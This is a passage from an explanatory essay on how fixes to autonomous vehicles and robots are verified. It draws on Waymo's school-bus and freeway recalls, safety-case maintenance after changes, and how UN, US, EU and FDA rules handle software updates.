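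$$T_{\text{any improvement}} = \frac{3}{12/37} \approx 9 \qquad\qquad T_{\text{tenfold fall}} = \frac{3}{1.2/37} \approx 92$$

About nine comparable weekdays without a citation would therefore support the claim that the rate had fallen at all, and about 92 would support a tenfold fall. These figures are calculated as if the old rate were known exactly. Twelve citations in 37 weekdays are also compatible with a true average of only about six over that period, which would roughly double both figures.

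The hotfix did not get a convincing trial on even the easier test. The violation on 1 December came on the tenth weekday after the rollout ended, and the nine weekdays in between included Thanksgiving.

The record since March looks much better. If it began on 1 April, and schools were closed from the start of June to the middle of August, it covers about 100 school days up to 9 November, slightly fewer without public holidays. Taken at face value, this is roughly enough to support a tenfold fall in citations. But it is evidence about the combined effect of everything Waymo had changed by April, possibly including the instructions to its remote staff. Little of the improvement can be credited to the hotfix of the previous November, because incidents continued for months afterwards.

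The citation record can also miss violations, because a camera or a police officer has to record the car and an official has to decide to issue a ticket. The bus in the January incident had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, but buses elsewhere may not have them. The first known incident involving the fault, on 22 September, led to no citation. If a district stopped sending tickets, Waymo's record would improve without any change in its cars.

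School holidays also weaken the record, including single days during the term when schools close for teacher training. The fleet has grown, however. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for the school-bus fault and 4,488 in November 2026. More cars should encounter more school buses, which would make each citation-free weekday stronger evidence. But if many of the new cars operate where buses have no cameras, the extra encounters will rarely lead to a citation.

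Waymo could settle much of this by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars met each month and how many times a car moved too early, ticketed or not. It should be able to estimate both from its recordings, since its own monitoring found the September event. It would also need to list separately the encounters where a remote assistant intervened.

### Freeway closures in spring

Waymo's trouble with freeway closures started in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and entered construction zones planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced operating measures that improved its awareness of closures and its response to them.

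On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction in a different way, by driving between the cones that separated those lanes from an open one. Waymo told NHTSA that its software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Correcting the first fault requires changing the software's priorities, while correcting the second requires improving its perception.

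Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. When it reported the recall, 26E035, on 12 June, it was still developing the remedy, according to NHTSA (2026). The software it began installing on 16 June addressed both possible faults by improving the recognition of construction zones and giving them a higher priority relative to other hazards. It also made cars slow down whenever they detected that they might be in such a zone, which should limit the harm if the other two changes failed. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, four days before the last cars received the update.

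### The same symptom in autumn

The recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction zone. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic (The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder.

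California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November after incidents in construction zones, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions for similar ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. Waymo also suspended freeway driving in its other markets, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reported.

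On 19 November Waymo filed a second recall for closed freeway lanes, 26E086. It covers 4,488 cars and has no final remedy yet. As with the flooded roads, Waymo is keeping the cars away from the hazard in the interim. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

On the same day, Waymo filed a separate recall concerning junctions where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's signals before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times. It is too early to tell from the cars' record on the road whether the fix works, and the experience with school buses is a reason to keep checking.

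The second recall came within six months of the first and for the same symptom, which means that the first remedy, and the tests behind it, did not keep the cars out of closed lanes. A Waymo spokesperson told Engadget that both recalls were standard steps as the company expands into more complex driving, and a company that reports and corrects faults will file recalls.

### A quiet summer

The freeway case also illustrates how a long period without incidents can mislead. Between 11 April and 18 May, a period of 38 days, Waymo's filing lists entries into construction zones on three days. It makes sense to count days here instead of cars, since the seven cars on 18 May were hardly seven independent failures. At three bad days in 38, the rule of three requires about 38 clear days to show an improvement. (The true requirement was probably lower, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part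 of that time.)

The second recall's list of incidents starts on 1 October, which doesn't prove that there were none in the 98 days from 25 June to the end of September. If there were none, the June remedy would have passed this test easily and then been followed by at least eight incidents in 37 days.

It would not be very unusual for the test to fail this way, because the rule assumes a constant rate. Waymo expanded its service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August, according to Engadget, so its cars may have encountered more closures or unfamiliar kinds. Waymo may also have released new software in the meantime, and road crews may have worked at different hours. Nobody has established that any of these caused the autumn incidents. As with the school buses, the record would be more informative if Waymo also published how many closures its cars encountered.

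While the ban lasts, Waymo can't collect this evidence from driverless cars on California freeways. It plans to continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, and it can test any new software on replays of the 24 incidents from spring and autumn before trying it on the road.

### The earlier query into Tesla's Autopilot

NHTSA had already questioned an over-the-air remedy in a much larger fleet. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to supervise it. Tesla's update added warnings and checks.

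In April 2024 the agency opened a recall query after drivers crashed cars that already had the update. It identified 20 such crashes. It was also concerned that part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse it. The query was still open more than a year later.

Tesla's remedy is harder to evaluate than Waymo's hotfix because it had to change what drivers did. A driver may have ignored the new warnings or never switched on the optional part of the update, so a later crash doesn't necessarily mean the warnings malfunctioned.

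### An incomplete fix, another cause or a new fault

When an incident follows a fix, the original fault may remain in some situations, a different fault may have produced the same symptom, or a later update may have introduced a new fault, as the August 2025 release did with school buses. Engineers can often tell which of these happened by replaying a recording of the incident through several versions of the software.

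The table shows the results they might expect from one school-bus incident in early 2026. "Stays" means the car remains stopped for the bus.

| Explanation | Before August 2025 | August release | November hotfix | Version on the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hotfix was incomplete | Stays | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |
| An older, different cause | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |
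| A regression after the hotfix | Stays | Either | Stays | Drives on |

If the car stayed put when running the August release but drove on when running the hotfix, the hotfix would probably be the cause, perhaps through one of its other changes. Engineers should also check the car's internal records. If the fix was incomplete, they should find that the car again moved because its software had classified it as blocking a priority vehicle.

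For the incident on 12 January, the replay would also have to include the remote assistant's answer. Engineers could run each version once with "No" and once with "Yes". If every version drove on after "No" and stayed stopped after "Yes", the problem would be the answer or how much the car relied on it. That would suggest a different cause, but only for this incident, and NHTSA is investigating many others.

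The autumn freeway incidents could have more explanations. The June recall covered only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, whereas the November recall also covers the sixth generation. If some of the cars that entered closed lanes in autumn were sixth-generation ones, the June recall did not cover them, and their failures would be little evidence of how well its remedy worked on the others. The Highway Patrol incident may be a separate problem, because responding to officers slowing traffic is a different task from responding to a row of cones.

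Waymo's next step should depend on why the further incidents happened. If the fix was incomplete, Waymo should strengthen it and test the new version on the situations the old one missed. If the incidents had a different cause, Waymo should keep the existing fix and develop another. A rollback is likely to help only if a software update introduced the problem.

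## Renewing the safety case and legal approval after a change

Waymo didn't need NHTSA's approval before sending its cars the school-bus and freeway fixes, because US law let the company decide for itself whether the fixes were ready. Other laws require companies to produce some of the proof of readiness earlier, or to show it to someone outside the company. Under all of these laws, engineers have to work out how much of what they knew about the old version still holds for the new one.

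They often organise that knowledge as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The case contains claims, such as "the robot stops before it reaches a person", and evidence, which might be a test result, a mathematical proof or a record from service. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claims.

### Following one change through the case

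Suppose a warehouse robot travels at up to 1.5 metres per second. Its safety controller orders a stop when a laser scanner detects someone within 1 metre. Tests show that the brakes engage within 0.2 seconds and then slow the robot by 2 metres per second squared. For a person standing still, the argument is a short calculation, in which v is the speed, t the delay and b the braking:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 1.5 \times 0.2 + \frac{1.5^2}{2 \times 2} \approx 0.86 \text{ m}$$

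The robot needs 0.86 metres and has 1 metre, so the claim holds.

The manufacturer now releases motor firmware that brakes more gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, to reduce wear on the wheels. An engineer does an impact analysis, which means looking for every claim that depends on the changed part. The old brake tests no longer apply, so she repeats them and finds that the new firmware brakes as designed. But the calculated stopping distance is now 1.05 metres, so the robot could hit the person.

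She raises the detection distance to 1.2 metres. That is another change, so she also has to look for claims that depend on the distance. The robot will now stop for people further away, so it may stop more often in a narrow aisle that leads to an emergency exit.

| Evidence | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brake tests | Repeat | The new firmware controls the brakes |
| Delay before braking | Repeat | The stop order passes through the new firmware |
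| Scanner trials | Reuse | The scanner is the same, and the trials covered people up to 3 metres away |
| Proof that the controller's stop logic is correct | Reuse | The logic is the same, and the proof holds for any distance setting |
| Tests of grip during braking | Reuse | A load slips less under gentler braking |
| Trials in aisles near exits | Repeat | The robot now stops further from people |

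Recording the reasons for each decision is as important as recording the decision, because if the manufacturer later fits a different scanner, the next engineer can see that the scanner trials no longer apply. The engineer should also record the hashes of the unchanged files, because the claim that the scanner software is the same needs evidence too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends time-stamping all such evidence and linking it automatically to earlier versions.

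The affected claims are harder to find in a real safety case with hundreds of claims. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) reviews methods that search for patterns in the argument, analyse its wording, or follow recorded links between the system and the case. At least one of these methods still needs a person to check the results and discard false alarms.

An interface contract can narrow the search for claims affected by an update. It specifies what one part of the robot must provide to the others, such as braking of at least 2 metres per second squared. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says that an update that keeps its contract may need only local checks, while one that changes the interface may invalidate several claims that depend on it. If the new firmware had still met the braking requirement, the engineer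 could have stopped after testing the brakes and the delay. However, a contract covers only what somebody thought to include. One that specified the format of Jeep's telematics messages, but not how the hybrid processor should handle an incomplete message, would not have prevented the loss of drive power.

Safety evidence can also go out of date when nobody has updated the robot. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists new tools, loads, users, workspaces and newly discovered hazards among the changes that need impact analysis. It suggests that targeted tests may be enough for minor changes. A different robot body, more physical power, new hazards or a change in core behaviour may require re-evaluating the whole system.

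### Why new weights make more evidence stale

A retrained policy has no equivalent of the brake calculation. If the engineers behind release 42 had reused the gripper's old test with a soft 2 kg package, the safety case would have listed a grip of 20 N when the robot was applying 15 N.

In a real neural network, nobody can list the behaviours that depend on a particular weight, so engineers should treat all evidence about the old policy's behaviour as out of date until they have repeated the tests behind it or found a specific reason to keep it. They can still reuse the test scenarios, the equipment, and the evidence about parts that don't depend on the policy, such as the brakes.

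In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang and colleagues describe how changing one component of a robot that plans with a learned simulator can leave others out of date. New software for interpreting images can make the simulator's estimates of its own uncertainty unreliable, and a new simulator can invalidate the safety margins and filters that engineers tuned to the old one. They warn that a robot's successful adaptation to new conditions isn't evidence that it is still safe, and they found little direct evidence that anyone can recertify such systems automatically.

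A separate safety controller reduces the work of renewing the safety case. If the controller stops the robot near people whatever the policy commands, the claim that the robot won't run into anyone can remain valid after the policy changes. The controller doesn't help with hazards it is too simple to recognise, such as a slipping package or a school bus with its stop arm out.

Engineers can also argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* includes among its standard claims. Tests always leave some uncertainty, so engineers must allow some tolerance in the comparison. If each update may lower a success rate by half a percentage point, ten updates could lower it by five points even though each one passes its comparison with the previous version. Engineers can detect this decline by also comparing each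 version with a fixed older one. The argument is still inadequate if the old version was dangerous, because the new one could be just as dangerous.

Evidence from service can then strengthen or weaken the safety case. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Zacchi (2026) attaches measurements called safety performance indicators to individual claims. Confidence in a claim rises gradually while its indicator stays within a limit and falls immediately when the indicator breaches it. If Waymo had used such an indicator for stopped school buses, the violation on 1 December 2025 would have lowered confidence in the hotfix within weeks of its release.

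### Assurance 2.0 and a car driven by one network

Engineers who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they may look mainly for supporting evidence. Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is meant to counter this with defeaters, which are specific reasons why an argument might be wrong. For the warehouse robot, one defeater might be that engineers tested the brakes on dry concrete but the warehouse floor is sometimes wet. The engineers must refute each defeater or explicitly accept the remaining risk.

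The framework doesn't specify which claims a complete case should contain. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template that does. Most of the researchers work at the University of Warwick, and one works at Wayve, the British self-driving company whose system they used as a case study.

The template divides a vehicle's life into 15 stages, from collecting requirements to installing updates in the field. For each stage, engineers make one claim about each of five subjects: the people, tools, materials, methods and organisation. They make a second claim for each subject, that somebody has properly checked it. That makes at least 150 claims, so the researchers collect them in spreadsheets before drawing diagrams.

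For the change management stage, the evidence on methods is a set of documented procedures for assessing a change's impact, retesting the system, tracking versions, updating the safety case and informing the people affected. An audit report supports each procedure.

Chen and colleagues filled in three of the 15 spreadsheets for Wayve's AV2.0, which uses a single neural network for all driving tasks. They showed that engineers can apply the template to such a system and identify the documents it needs. They did not report driving results or follow a new set of weights through the process. New weights would have been a demanding test, because a single network has no boundary between perception and planning where an engineer could stop tracing the effects of a change.

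Much of the evidence also concerns how the company works, such as a test manager's résumé and a report confirming that the manager is qualified. Good procedures make mistakes less likely, but a company can follow all of them and still release a car that passes stopped school buses. Engineers can use a template with 150 parts as a reminder to consider each stage, but they can't use it to identify the hazards they have missed.

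People still have to judge whether a test manager is competent and whether a document is good enough. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their qualitative criteria are insufficient for complex evidence, and leave better measures and automatic diagram drawing to future work.

### Regenerating an argument from proofs

If a computer produced the evidence, it can produce it again after a change. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) built a program that does this for part of a safety case, described in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*. They note that existing methods of maintaining safety cases are mostly manual and error-prone, and that impact analysis tends to be too pessimistic, so engineers repeat work they could have reused.

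The demonstration used a model of a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. A safety controller slows the robot when radiation reaches a warning level and stops it at a critical level. Engineers specify what to check, such as whether critical radiation always leads to a stop or how likely the robot is to enter a forbidden zone, and a model checker called PRISM calculates the answers.

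When an engineer saves the file of properties, the program runs PRISM again and rewrites the argument. The main claim in the new argument is that the robot satisfies the set of properties. Under it is a separate claim for each property, linked to that property's exact definition and latest result. Nobody has to copy numbers by hand, so an old result can't stay in the safety case by accident. The researchers also used RoboChart to check the controller's logic, for example to confirm that the controller can never get stuck in a state with no possible next step. But engineers must link these results to the argument by hand.

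Regenerating an argument doesn't establish that the model still matches the robot. The PRISM model has only three radiation levels: safe, warning and critical. Suppose an update doubles the dose at which the robot treats radiation as critical. The property "critical radiation always leads to a stop" still holds in the model, so the program produces the same claim, although the robot now keeps moving through radiation that used to stop it. An engineer has to notice that the meaning of "critical" has changed.

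Abeywickrama and colleagues also describe a future version of their method that could handle updates after deployment by classifying each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain. It would then use the estimated cost and importance of new evidence to decide what to repeat first. So far they have built only the part that works during design, and they leave learned components to future work. The method therefore suits a small safety controller much better than the learned policy that the controller supervises.

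### When the law requires proof

The laws below differ in when a company must prove that a change is safe and in who checks the proof.

| Law | When proof is due | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | Before release, if the update affects an approved feature | The vehicle approval authority |
| US vehicle safety law | Mainly after a defect appears | The manufacturer, then NHTSA if it investigates |
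| EU AI Act | Before use, after a substantial modification | The provider or an independent body, depending on the system |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Before use, after a substantial modification | Whoever made the modification, plus an independent body for some learned safety functions |
| US medical device law, with a change control plan | In advance, for a listed range of changes | The FDA reviews the plan, and the manufacturer tests each change |

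UN Regulation 156 covers software updates for road vehicles in countries that apply it, including Japan and the members of the EU. The EU has required it for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. An authority first inspects the manufacturer's system for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must then assess and record whether each update affects any feature the authority approved, or anything else the vehicle needs to operate safely. If an approved feature might no longer match its approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing the update.

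The regulation also introduced a software identification number, the RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of another UN regulation, so R79SWIN identifies the software relevant to a car's approval under Regulation 79, which covers steering. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port and check it against the approval. The number changes only when an update leads to a new or extended approval. Two cars with the same RXSWIN can therefore run different software, though a hash of their software files would differ.

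Regulation 156 depends heavily on the manufacturer's own impact analysis. If a manufacturer believed that a connectivity update like Jeep's couldn't affect driving, it could have recorded that conclusion and released the update without asking the authority.

### The new UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted two sets of rules for self-driving vehicles. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority must approve a vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a parallel standard that the United States, Canada and China can adopt into their own law (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Both require a safety case, an audited safety management system, and safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver.

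Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 28 July gives countries six months to object, after which the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them have objected. The secretary of the UN working party responsible for the regulation expects it to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

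The rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring in service than on fixed tests with a pass mark, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. This suits driving, where no short list of tests could cover every street. But it makes updates harder to judge, because an authority has to decide whether the argument in the safety case still holds, rather than repeat the old test and compare the scores. A list of future work from May 2026, also on GlobalAutoRegs, includes "system updates and thresholds", which suggests that the negotiators had not settled how large a change must be to need further scrutiny.

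Sandhu and colleagues also list a ban on self-modifying AI among the requirements. This would presumably prevent a car from retraining itself on the road but allow a manufacturer to retrain the network centrally and submit the new version for approval.

### Self-certification and recall in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA doesn't approve vehicles before sale and doesn't normally approve software updates before release. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days, notify owners and correct the defect for free. The manufacturer designs the remedy, but NHTSA can later investigate whether it was adequate, as the agency is doing with Waymo's school-bus hotfix.

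This allows fast corrections, such as Waymo's same-day flood restrictions. But a weak remedy reaches the public before anyone outside the company has examined it, and the agency may need many months to find out why further incidents occurred.

States can require proof earlier. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving works almost like an approval system, since the company must provide evidence before its driverless cars can return to freeways, but the state imposed it only after a series of incidents. Global Technical Regulation 26 won't change the federal system by itself, because each country decides whether and how to adopt it.

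### What counts as a substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when somebody substantially modifies a high-risk AI system. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements, or if it changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented don't count as substantial.

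This gives manufacturers a reason to plan retraining early. It helps less with urgent fixes, which usually correct faults nobody foresaw. The definition also leaves unclear whether a fix that restores compliance "affects" compliance, so a manufacturer might need legal advice before sending an update that makes its robots safer.

In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Whether the duties apply directly to a robot depends on its use and on which product laws cover it. Road vehicles are mostly exempt because the EU regulates them through type approval.

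The EU Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027, covers most industrial robots and has a different test. A physical or digital change is substantial if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and the machine then needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

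If a warehouse fits its robot with a much heavier gripper and has to add a protective device that changes the safety controls, the change would probably meet the definition, and the warehouse would take on the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected parts. A retrained policy that drops packages more often also increases a risk, but it could fall outside the definition because it may not need a new guard or a stronger frame. Updates that the manufacturer planned from the start also fall outside it, so the original assessment has to cover them. The regulation requires manufacturers to consider in advance how a machine that learns is intended to change. If machine learning performs a safety function and its behaviour can evolve, an independent body has to take part in the assessment.

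### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. Frequently retraining a device's AI model would be impractical if every new version needed its own review. Since December 2022, US law has explicitly allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI-based devices, finalised in December 2024, a plan should describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make and how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then release any change that follows the plan without a new application.

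For example, a surgical robot's software might highlight blood vessels on a screen. The robot's plan could let the manufacturer retrain the software on images from more hospitals, provided that each new version finds at least 95% of the vessels in a fixed test set and at least 92% at every hospital. The plan would not let the manufacturer add recommendations about where to cut.

The limits need careful design, because a version that falls short can pass by luck. Suppose a version must find at least 95% of the vessels in a test set of 500. A version with a true detection rate of 94% has about a 20% chance of passing. If the manufacturer trains ten such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 90%. (The true figure would be lower, because versions tested on the same images tend to make similar mistakes.) A good plan would therefore limit the number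 of attempts or use new test images.

A similar plan could suit warehouse or household robots. A regulator might allow a manufacturer to retrain a gripper for new kinds of packages as long as the gripper stays below a maximum speed and force and passes a fixed set of grip tests. Release 42 would have passed unless the tests included a soft 2 kg package. The regulator would be approving the tests as much as the changes, so it would need experts who could spot missing tests.

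### Fast fixes and independent checks

The main argument for fast approval is that robots remain dangerous until they are fixed. Another is that if every release takes months to approve, manufacturers will tend to combine many changes in one large release, which is harder to examine and roll back than several small ones.

The argument for an independent check is that the people who missed a fault often design the tests for the fix, and may repeat their mistaken assumption. Their employer also loses money while its robots are idle. An outside examiner with legal powers could demand information that companies keep from the public, such as how many remote staff Waymo has per car. But an examiner may know the system less well than its designers do, and can't be expected to catch every fault.

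An operator can roughly estimate when a check is worth the delay. Suppose a fleet of 4,000 robots has a known hazard that causes one incident per 20,000 robot-days. An update removes the hazard but has a 5% chance of introducing a new fault, which would cause 40 incidents before the operator could reverse the update. An independent check takes ten days and catches half of such faults.

| Situation | Incidents while waiting | Incidents the check prevents, on average |
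|---|---|---|
| Safety fix, robots unrestricted | 2 | 1 |
| Safety fix, restriction removes 90% of the hazard | 0.2 | 1 |
| New feature that corrects no hazard | 0 | 1 |

With these numbers, the delay does more harm than good only if the robots keep working without restrictions. This supports letting operators restrict or stop their robots immediately, without anyone's approval, but requiring an independent check before they lift the restriction. Updates that only add features can wait for the check in any case. The calculation leaves out the harm from restricting robots, which may be serious if, for example, a hospital depends on them.

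Some hazards must be fixed before an independent check can be finished, even if the robots' operation is restricted in the meantime. Regulators will probably need a fast route that lets companies release urgent fixes first and have them independently checked afterwards. Companies would have an incentive to send other changes through the same route. Waymo's school-bus and construction-zone fixes both came with other improvements, which may well have been useful but gave the engineers more to test. Regulators should therefore limit the fast route to the change needed to remove the hazard.

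That condition is reasonable for a speed limit, a map or a few lines of code, where an examiner can see what has changed. It is much harder to apply to a retrained network, because even brief training can alter behaviour unrelated to the fault. A manufacturer that wants to correct weights quickly would do better to get a change control plan approved beforehand, with tests that cover the robot's other dangerous behaviours as well as the one the update is meant to fix.
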